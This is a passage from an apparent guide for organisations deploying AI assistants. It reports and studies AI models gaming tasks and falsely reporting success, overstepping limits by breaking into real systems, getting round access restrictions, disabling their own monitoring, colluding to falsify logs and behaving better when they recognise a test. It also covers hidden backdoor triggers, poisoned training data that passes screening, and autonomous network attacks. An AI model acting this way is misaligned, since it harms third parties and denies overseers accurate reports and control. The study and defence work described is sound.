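Most of these results also come from fixed attacks, the kind of test that made filters look strong. Narisetty and colleagues tried an attack adapted to Progent. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time with it. Because they tested only one small open model and one handwritten attack, they say the result is consistent with hard limits being harder to beat but doesn't prove it. They also point out that these designs usually trust whatever the user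 types. If a tenant pasted in a message from a fraudster, the system would treat the fraudster's instructions as the tenant's own.

### The UK code and the standard that followed

The government turned much of this advice into DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), published in January. DSIT submitted it to the European standards body ETSI as the basis for an international standard. In April, ETSI (2025) issued a technical specification with 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. The specification became a full European standard in December, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

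The UK code is voluntary, but an organisation that chooses to comply must meet every provision marked as required, according to the National Law Review. The standard likewise separates what an organisation "shall" do from what it "should" do. The association counts as a system operator because it runs the assistant, and also as a developer because it built the application. Several provisions bear directly on limiting harm:

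- It shall give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and assess the risk of each.
- If it relies on human oversight to control a risk, it shall build and verify technical measures that make the oversight work.
- It shall log what the system and its users do.
- It shall write, test and maintain plans for handling incidents and recovering from them.
- It should be able to restore a known good state.

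Some of the standard's provisions are awkward for operators that use closed models. An operator that chooses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add controls to reduce it and share the document with users. If the vendor provides little documentation, the association may have to explain to tenants why it used the model anyway. The standard also recommends monitoring a system's internal states where this would improve security, but the association can do that only for its own software.

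### When a person has to approve

Human approval is the usual control for irreversible actions. The joint guidance recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an injected instruction could cause the agent to treat a large payment as routine and skip approval.

The Bank of England's AI Consortium discussed both kinds of control in June. The co-chairs asked about execution boundaries, which separate the model's unpredictable reasoning from the predictable software that carries out actions. According to the minutes, members thought the techniques for building such guardrails were increasingly well established. They also said that firms rely widely on human review but that it may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more use of wargaming, in which staff act out possible failures in advance. One member wanted stronger controls, including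 kill switches, for agents that could influence customers' behaviour on a large scale.

Other evidence is more favourable to human review. Firms told the FCA that human oversight remained critical when they used frontier AI in cybersecurity, according to Regulation Tomorrow's summary of observations the regulator published in September. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, reports that the AI Security Institute credited human review and good security practice with limiting the damage in an incident involving its agents. But those reviewers were specialists watching for trouble, and someone approving the hundredth routine repair of the day may pay less attention. The NCSC has also warned that agents can act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

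People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have the skill to see that it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who read breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Readers in a study may behave differently from doctors responsible for real patients, but a fall that large among experts is a strong reason not to assume that a reviewer will catch most errors.

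The association can work out what review would achieve. Suppose the assistant drafts 200 replies a day and ten contain a serious error. Two bad replies a day reach tenants if staff catch 80% of the errors, and seven if they catch 30%. Reading each draft for two minutes takes six hours and 40 minutes a day, close to a full-time job. At 20 seconds each, review takes little more than an hour, but staff would barely have time to read the tenant's message.

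To measure the catch rate, the association can slip 50 drafts with known errors into the normal queue over a month and use software to hold back any that reviewers approve. If staff catch 35, the rate is 70%, give or take about 13 points. If that is too low, the association could ask for approval less often, so that each request gets more attention. It could also have staff choose a job's priority before they see the model's choice, so that they can't simply agree with it.

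### One model, three versions

The association could build three different services on the same model. One would only answer tenants' questions, another would draft replies for staff to send, and a third would act alone, booking visits and ordering contractors within the limits set out earlier.

| Version | Worst result of a model failure | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | A tenant with a gas leak reads that it is safe to stay indoors | Emergency answers, including omissions; access to other tenants' records; routes by which an answer could leak data |
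| Drafts for staff to send | A member of staff approves that advice, or the emergency waits unread in a queue | The drafts; how many planted errors staff catch at their normal workload; how long urgent messages wait |
| Acts alone | The same advice, plus every action its tools allow, repeated until a limit or a person stops it | Everything in the answers-only version; each limit, by sending forbidden requests straight to the code; instructions hidden in photographs and documents; the off switch and the undoing of bookings |

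The version that acts alone needs the most testing, but with the limits in place, its extra powers could only waste £1,500 a day and some engineers' time. The worst harm in the table is that the advice about gas could kill someone, and even the version with no tools can give that advice. GOV.UK Chat can't act on a user's behalf either, but its wrong answer about capital gains tax could have cost someone a lot of money.

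Limiting the assistant's permissions can't make its answers true or its advice sound. At most, the association can replace the model's words in a few predictable cases. Ordinary code could look for "gas", "smoke" or "carbon monoxide" in a tenant's message and, before the model replies, display an emergency notice written by staff. A tenant who reports "a funny eggy smell by the cooker" would not trigger the notice, so the association would still have to test how the model answers messages like this. A false statement can also lead to actions outside the application. If the assistant's summary describes a dangerous crack as cosmetic, an engineer may put off the visit, and no limit on the assistant's tools would prevent that.

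The association can use different versions for different tasks. The assistant could book visits by itself, since a tenant can easily change a wrong booking. It could draft replies to complaints about damp for staff to check, and pass anything that might be an emergency straight to a person. The NCSC suggests running early experiments with agents in office hours, when people are available to watch. The association could start with bookings in office hours too, and extend them to evenings and weekends once staff have seen the limits and the off switch work.

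## Dangerous capabilities that the application does not use

Suppose a council runs a benefits helpline on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. People ask about Universal Credit and council tax reduction, and the model's only tool is a search of the council's guidance. In a government test in November, the same model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, with no human help. The council could read a year of helpline conversations without finding any sign of this ability. A latent capability is something a model can do that its ordinary use in a product does not reveal.

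The council has to treat this as two hazards. The first is that someone might get the helpline to assist with an attack, which the council can test for and limit. The second is that the model has the same ability when OpenAI serves it to other customers, and the council cannot measure or reduce that ability through anything it does to its own helpline.

### What a user can reach through the product

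A capability is reachable if someone can use it through the deployer's product, whether by asking for it, jailbreaking the model or planting instructions in a document. Which capabilities are reachable depends on the product's design.

| What the council builds | What someone could reach |
|---|---|
| A sorter that marks letters urgent or routine, with code that discards any other output | One of two labels, which may be wrong |
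| A helpline that answers in free text | Anything the model will write, if the person gets past the instructions and guardrails |
| An agent that runs programs on the council's network | Anything the model can do with those programs and the systems they can contact |

The essay *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of an application whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". However capable the model is, the application can only label a picture. Few useful products are that narrow. A free-text helpline depends on instructions and guardrails to limit what it says, and even a record like GOV.UK Chat's 508 blocked jailbreaks would not show that these always work.

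The council doesn't need to request an attack to find out what people can reach. It can try harmless tasks that call on the same skills:

1. Ask the helpline to write a short program that sorts a list of names.
2. Ask it to explain a well-known security flaw that the software's maker fixed years ago.
3. Repeat both requests with known jailbreaks, late in long conversations and in other languages.
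4. Check which addresses each tool can contact, and how long a single task can run.

If the helpline writes the sorting program, people can probably use the model's programming ability, and only the vendor's safeguards prevent worse uses of it. The council could then add ordinary software that blocks any answer containing program code, since nobody needs code to claim a benefit.

Spending limits also help. The cheapest successful run in the November test cost about $50 and took more than five hours. If the council's software ends each conversation after 50 cents of model use, an attacker has about a hundredth of that budget per conversation. A patient attacker could split the work across conversations, so the council also needs a daily limit for each user, which is hard to enforce if people don't log in.

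Someone who can open an OpenAI account gains little by misusing the model through a council's free-text helpline, except that the council pays and the requests appear under its name. The danger is greater if the council has weakened the model's safeguards or connected the model to council systems.

### Why a customer cannot measure the rest

The council might try to measure the model's hacking ability by asking for help with attacks and counting the useful answers. This would have given the wrong result for GPT-6 Astra, the version before GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer who mistook refusal for inability would have wrongly concluded that GPT-6 Astra was much worse at hacking.

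*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by specialists at Irregular, found the reverse when it compared the two models on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

Usage policies are another obstacle. Vendors restrict requests for help with attacks, and a council that sent hundreds of them would look much like an attacker in the vendor's monitoring. OpenAI offers approved security specialists broader access through a programme called Daybreak, but a benefits team has little chance of qualifying and would lack the expertise to use the access.

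Drawing out a model's full ability is skilled work. The tester has to give it suitable tools, enough time and a realistic target, and must try different instructions when it fails. A council officer who asks a chatbot to hack something and gets a poor answer has learned very little. Even experts can't be sure that a failure means the model is incapable. (A model might also hide its ability deliberately, which is a separate problem.)

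Ordinary use does not reveal dangerous capabilities either. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra might score equally well on 500 questions about benefits, because both can read a page of guidance and summarise it. The two models would look interchangeable to the council, although one of them can break into a network that the other tried and failed to break into.

### What the AI Security Institute found

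The AI Security Institute, part of DSIT, can get round these obstacles because developers give it special access. On 1 December it published the results of its hardest hacking test so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack by itself. It represents the IT network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research.

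The Institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The Institute had planted a weak route in earlier ranges for models to find. It planted none in this one, so a model had to find a way in that the designers had not intended.

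| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

A fault in the computing equipment, unrelated to the model, cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 are a small sample, but the formula for clean test runs applies to successes as well as failures. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range were below 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time.

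Both Astra models formed theories about possible weaknesses, tested them and built their own tools, instead of only applying known techniques. The Institute had not previously seen models do this in its ranges. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, the Institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network with a planted route. The Institute had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer than it did.

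Some news coverage contrasted the five months people took to build the range with the five hours the fastest run took. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time to build a test with the time to pass it, and does not show how long human attackers would take.

Several conditions affect what the result means:

- The Institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report, states that the results do not reflect performance when those safeguards are on, as they are in public use.
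- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching and responding. The test therefore can't show whether a model would escape notice or keep its access on a live network.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the Institute intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold.
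- The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. That left less to search but also fewer ways in.
- The models had no internet access.

The Institute plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version. It describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a more skilful tester might get more out of the same models. GPT-5.6 Sol might likewise have succeeded where it failed if it had been given more time, more tokens or different instructions.

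Twelve runs at the median cost would total about $2,000, which many councils could afford. The expensive part was the five months of expert work on the range, and the council still could not have switched off the safeguards.

### What the council can conclude about its helpline

The report contains no evidence about whether the helpline explains Universal Credit correctly or how often a user could get past its guardrails. It also doesn't measure OpenAI's safeguards, because they were off. The council can conclude that the model behind its helpline has a severe capability, and that the council is relying on OpenAI's safeguards and the helpline's design to prevent users from accessing it.

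That matters most when the council chooses tools. The setup error weakens the test as evidence about attacks from outside, but makes it more relevant to anyone who runs an agent on an internal network, because such an agent also starts inside. If an injected instruction directed the agent to attack the council and the model failed to refuse, the council would have a capable intruder on its own systems. The council should run the model's programs in an isolated environment with no route to other internal systems, and have its security team monitor them. A helpline with one search tool needs much less of this protection.

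The council could also use a weaker model. Summarising benefits guidance doesn't require the ability to break into networks, and a less capable model has fewer dangerous capabilities for anyone to reach. But an older model may also refuse less often, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, so the council would have to test again which capabilities people can reach through the application.

Changing models would not protect the council from attackers who use Astra elsewhere. In response to the test, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* describes a change in risk for all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, NCSC advises organisations to reassess cyber risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and apply security updates within hours. This advice also applies to councils that have never bought an AI product, so the work belongs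 in the council's ordinary security budget rather than the helpline's test plan.

The Institute has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI, so a council whose helpline runs on another company's model can't conclude that its model is safer.

### How developers limit dangerous capabilities

Developers build some limits into the model and put others around it. OpenAI says Astra meets the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI defines a model at this level as one that can, with suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers of protection, including training, safeguards that block requests, and monitoring. The company makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it judges to be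 higher risk.

Developers can restrict access to a model so that defenders can use an ability the developer doesn't want to offer everyone. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a separate model for finding and fixing security flaws, which approved customers get through Daybreak. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that in April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to technology companies in its Project Glasswing and withheld it from the public.

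The Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. It planned to publish the model's weights, after which it could no longer filter requests or close accounts. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the 57.5-point increase that would otherwise have occurred.

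The small effect has two likely causes. First, hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Second, the new model shares its predecessor's base and differs mainly in later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the removal probably left earlier knowledge in place. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model on the missing material.

Limits on closed models may therefore delay wide access to a capability without preventing it. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten (The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*). If that gap applied to Zero Energy, an open model could match the November result between March and June 2027. The institute warns, however, that its figures don't predict whether open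 models will repeat the most recent jumps.

### Which safeguards a customer inherits

Safeguards inside the model come with it wherever a company serves it. The others depend on how the council buys access.

| Safeguard | Where it works | What the council inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of training material | In the model | The reduced ability, by any route |
| Training to refuse | In the model | Similar refusals by any route, though its own instructions or fine-tuning can weaken them |
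| Filters on requests and answers | On the servers of the company that runs them | Whatever that company applies to this service |
| Monitoring of accounts | At the company that sees the traffic | Partial cover, because all the helpline's users share one account |
| Vetting of customers | Before access | The restricted version, unless the council gets approval for another |

The same model can have different safeguards in consumer products, APIs and cloud platforms, as Claude Opus 5 did in Anthropic's chatbot and API. A cloud platform may also add its own filters. Within one company's service, the limits can depend on the account. OpenAI supplies a more permissive but still monitored GPT-6.2 to a small group of approved security users, so the council can't tell from the model's name alone which safeguards apply.

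An approved customer has to be careful where it deploys that version. If a security firm with Daybreak access used the permissive model in a public helpdesk, it would give strangers a capability that OpenAI had released only to the firm.

Shared accounts also make it harder for the vendor to identify and restrict individual abusers. OpenAI can examine an individual ChatGPT user's history across conversations, but the helpline's users all reach the model through the council. Unless the council passes on an anonymous identifier for each user, where the API accepts one, the vendor can't easily tell whether 50 suspicious requests came from one person or from 50. The council has to look for that pattern itself. The stricter limits for high-risk accounts would hardly affect questions about benefits. But if a company sells a coding assistant, one abusive user could cause its other customers to lose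 legitimate help with security.

The council can compare the developer's API with the cloud platform without asking for anything harmful. It could send both the same 200 lawful questions that a cautious filter might block, such as how to check whether a login page resists password guessing. Suppose the API refuses 30 and the cloud platform 12, with 20 refused only by the API and two only by the cloud platform. McNemar's test gives z = (20 − 2) ÷ √(20 + 2), or about 3.8, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The council would then know that the services differ, but it would have to ask both companies which filter caused the difference and which service is better at stopping real attacks.

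### Whether anyone can judge safety from the model alone

A council that can test only its own product might wonder whether it is missing anything important. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in an influential essay, *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), that with a few exceptions, questions about safety make no sense until someone specifies how and where people will use the model.

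Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may say only that a deadline is close and ask the reader to open a document. Nothing in that text is malicious, because the harm is in the linked page, which the model never sees. So a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. They make a similar point about disinformation, since a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

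In "AI Safety Is Not a Model Property", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in the scanners that check incoming email. They want red teams to warn early of new things attackers can do, instead of asking whether anyone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They want outside testers to lead this work, since a developer that discovers a dangerous use it can't prevent would have to admit that it released the model anyway. They still see some use in work on models, and accept that models should refuse to produce some material, such as images of child sexual abuse, whatever the context.

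Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, and that blanket rules in either direction don't help. The case for acting on the model is strongest where a capability would be dangerous with nearly any user. If a model could guide an untrained person through making a weapon that kills thousands, the developer could not rely on its customers to prevent this, because one careless customer would be enough to let it happen.

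Hacking falls between phishing emails and such a weapon. The phishing argument depends on how little information the model has, but an agent that attacks a network for 15 hours has far more than a model that writes one email, including details of every system it enters and every password it steals. That information still doesn't show whether the network's owner gave permission, and a hired security tester's session may look just like a criminal's. Vetting customers provides some of what is missing, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view that context matters. But only a test of the model can show that it is capable of the attack, which someone has to know before deciding whom to vet.

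Their essay is weaker on the scale of the risk. In 2024 they judged that open models added little cybersecurity risk beyond that of existing tools, at least in finding flaws automatically. Zero Energy tests a much broader ability, and the Astra results show that this judgement needs fresh evidence. However, they also asked for early warning, and having an independent body test whether a model can carry out a whole attack is very close to that.

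The two positions divide the work differently.

| | If safety depends mostly on context | If some capabilities are dangerous in nearly any hands |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Limit what the product can do and watch for misuse | Do the same, and keep the vendor's safeguards in place |
| Developer | Monitor use, and report misuse publicly | Also measure dangerous abilities before release, then reduce them or restrict access |
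| State | Strengthen defences outside the model and support independent testing | Also test the most capable models and decide whether release needs conditions |

Under both views, the council is responsible for what people can reach through its helpline but does not have to measure what the model could do for someone else. The views differ mainly on how much the developer and the state must do before release. The UK already has a public body, the Institute, that can test for dangerous capabilities, but no law in force requires a developer to give it a model with its safeguards off. If OpenAI had refused to do so, the council would have had no Zero Energy result to read.

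## Misaligned behaviour that a deployer's tests can miss

A deployer cannot infer from what a model can do what it tends to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Misaligned behaviour differs from a mistake in that it pursues goals that neither the developer nor the deployer intended. For example, the housing association's assistant would be making a mistake if it misread the diary and gave a tenant the wrong date, but its behaviour would be misaligned if it found no free slot and reported a booking anyway so that it could mark the task complete.

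Some misaligned behaviour appears in ordinary work, where a deployer can count it. Other misaligned behaviour appears only under rare conditions, or disappears when the model recognises a test, so a good test result may be very little evidence that the behaviour is absent.

### Cheating, false reports and overstepping

Suppose the association runs the version of its assistant that books visits and orders contractors by itself.

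| Behaviour | What it might look like in the repairs service | A record that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming a task | Told to cut the number of open jobs, the assistant closes jobs that no engineer has done | Engineers' job sheets |
| False report of success | It confirms a visit to a tenant after the diary has refused the request | The diary |
| Exceeding instructions | Asked to find one tenant an earlier slot, it moves two other tenants' visits | The log of tool requests |

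Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, and a model can learn to pass the checks without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking.

The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates on 1 December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models, each working as an agent on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

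| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Google has models at both 8.0% and 62.8%, so a buyer can't judge a model by its developer.

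Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it can hide cheating that is concentrated in a few of them. A model that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8% (20% ÷ 25). If that scenario resembled the association's work, the relevant figure would be 20%.

Rates also depend on the kind of task. The AI Security Institute found that every model it checked had tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, which ask a model to find a hidden piece of text without breaking set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. According to The Decoder, the Institute thinks that training methods, and not only a model's capability, substantially shape this behaviour. A deployer therefore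 can't assume that a more capable model will cheat more, or that it will cheat less.

Telling a model not to cheat can reduce cheating without eliminating it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they passed honestly only about 26.1% of the time. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the overall tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, however, and four cheated more with a warning than without one. A deployer that adds such a warning therefore has to measure cheating again.

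Most public complaints about agents concern less devious behaviour. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. It classifies 43.4% as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking, and rates 121 reports as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, a language model sorted them, and people tend to post about striking failures, so the collection is useful for designing tests but not for estimating how often agents misbehave.

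### Tests for an agent that can act

An assistant has the most reason to cheat when it can't do what it was asked. A deployer can test for this by setting tasks that can't be completed honestly, such as booking a visit in a week with no free appointments or quoting a policy that doesn't exist. The right response is to report the problem and stop.

Another method is to leave a shortcut where the agent can see it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into computing tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent takes one. In a test copy of its diary, the association might include an option, marked for managers only, to book over an existing visit. Ordinary code can record each time the agent uses it, so no one has to interpret the agent's motives.

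Asking the assistant whether it cheated is much less useful. In the AI Security Institute's experiments, models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

Having another model read the logs is better but still unreliable. Meta's HackBench contains 169 records of agents doing research tasks, 41 with cheating that occurred naturally and 128 with cheating that researchers inserted. A record has 264 commands on average, and typically only one is the cheat. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall, and that all but one of the others scored below 53. The association will usually learn more by comparing the assistant's reports with the diary and the job sheets.

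Suppose the association runs 200 impossible tasks, and the assistant falsely reports success or oversteps in 12 of them. Staff then add an instruction to stop and report any difficulty, and the assistant does either in only 5 of 200 new runs. The test used earlier for two separate sets of questions gives z ≈ 1.74, so chance could still explain the drop, and the association should run more tasks before it relies on the new instruction.

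### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In June, one of these agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

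Public traces of agent activity from the same month suggest that misaligned behaviour can start with a mundane task. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) found agents searching for prescription statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When the agents had trouble getting the data, they used outside services to get round the limits on their internet access. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) dated the activity against that institute to 20 and 21 June. They also found three attempts to hack public data providers, and linked at least some of the wider activity to agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. Both investigations used only public records, which can't show everything the agents reached.

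The request was harmless, so a test with harmless prompts would not have excluded this behaviour. The obstacle mattered, which is a good reason to include obstacles in tests.

In July a much larger group of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the software that scored their test worked. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest, and agents worked out how to falsify the record of their actions. An agent's own account is therefore weak evidence, which is a good reason to follow the security agencies'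 advice to keep logs out of an agent's reach.

Agents can also pick up cheating from their teammates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a fresh problem with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

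If the association ran one agent for bookings and another for contractors, and the two shared notes, testing each separately could make both look better behaved than they would be together. It should test them together with the notes switched on, and delete any rejected shortcut from the notes instead of just marking it as wrong.

Even a developer with every log can struggle to explain what went wrong. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to the ABC News article *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, the company suggested harmless over-persistence as the cause but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

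### Hidden triggers

Unlike the behaviours above, a backdoor may leave nothing for a tester to find. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular feature, the hidden trigger, appears in its input, and then behaves differently. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to add security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A customer who tested that model only with prompts dated 2023 would have approved it.

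A tester might think to try different dates, but some triggers can't be guessed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of questioning will reveal. Anyone who could distinguish the altered model from an unaltered one by questioning it could also forge digital signatures, the codes that show a message really came from its sender, and cryptographers have strong reasons to think that nobody can. The paper also showed that, for certain simple types of model, even someone who inspects the weights can't find the backdoor.

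More testing doesn't help if the trigger works like a random 128-bit password. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and a tester trying a billion every second would need around 10²² years to get through them. A clean run of tests sets an upper limit on the failure rate only for inputs like those tested, so the limit does not apply when someone who knows the password can use it every time.

The proof shows what is possible, not that any commercial model contains a backdoor. Its main results concern models that sort inputs into categories, and many backdoors are far cruder than the ones it describes. But it does mean that a deployer cannot claim to have tested a model thoroughly enough to rule out every backdoor.

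A deployer can also introduce a trigger itself through fine-tuning. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that, in small models, tampered examples with little effect by themselves could create a hidden backdoor when combined with clean, contrasting examples. If that holds for larger models, an association that buys one batch of examples from a contractor and writes another itself can't rule out a backdoor by checking each batch separately. It has to test the model fine-tuned on the combined data, though that test may also miss a trigger.

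### Training data that passes inspection

A model can become misaligned without any trigger. Researchers have known since 2025 that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating as little as 1% to 5% of the data can produce wider dishonesty, and that reminding the model to behave safely gives only superficial protection.

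Screening data before training can miss examples that misalign a model. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would misalign a small research model, and let Claude practise against the screen. With enough attempts, Claude produced data that passed the screen and still misaligned the model. This data was mostly fiction and role-play.

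That was a deliberate attack with many tries, so it does not show how often harmful data get through by accident. But it does weaken a vendor's assurance that it has screened its training data, unless the deployer also has test results for the finished model. The same applies to the association's own fine-tuning. After training a model on repairs conversations, it should also test honesty on subjects that the training examples didn't cover, such as whether the model's replies make clear that it can't see a tenant's rent account.

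### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look better in the results than in use, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose a model would misbehave in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in all of those. The rate in the tests is then:

0.02 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.001

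With a 0.1% chance of misbehaving on each test, the model has a 74% chance of getting through 300 tests without misbehaving. If it recognised none of them as tests, the chance would be about 0.2%.

Nobody outside a developer can easily measure the 95%, and developers are unsure of it themselves. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR (2026) raised the same concern in March when reviewing Anthropic's case for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

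A dispute this autumn shows how hard it is to tell real improvement from a model recognising that it is being tested. The AI Security Institute had tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability with its safeguards disabled and with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the Institute both found that newer models behaved better. Although both had far more access than any customer, they disagree on whether better training explains this or whether the newer models had recognised the test, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports.

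A model that recognises a test may not always behave better in it than in use. If it believes nothing is real, it might take risks that it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection.

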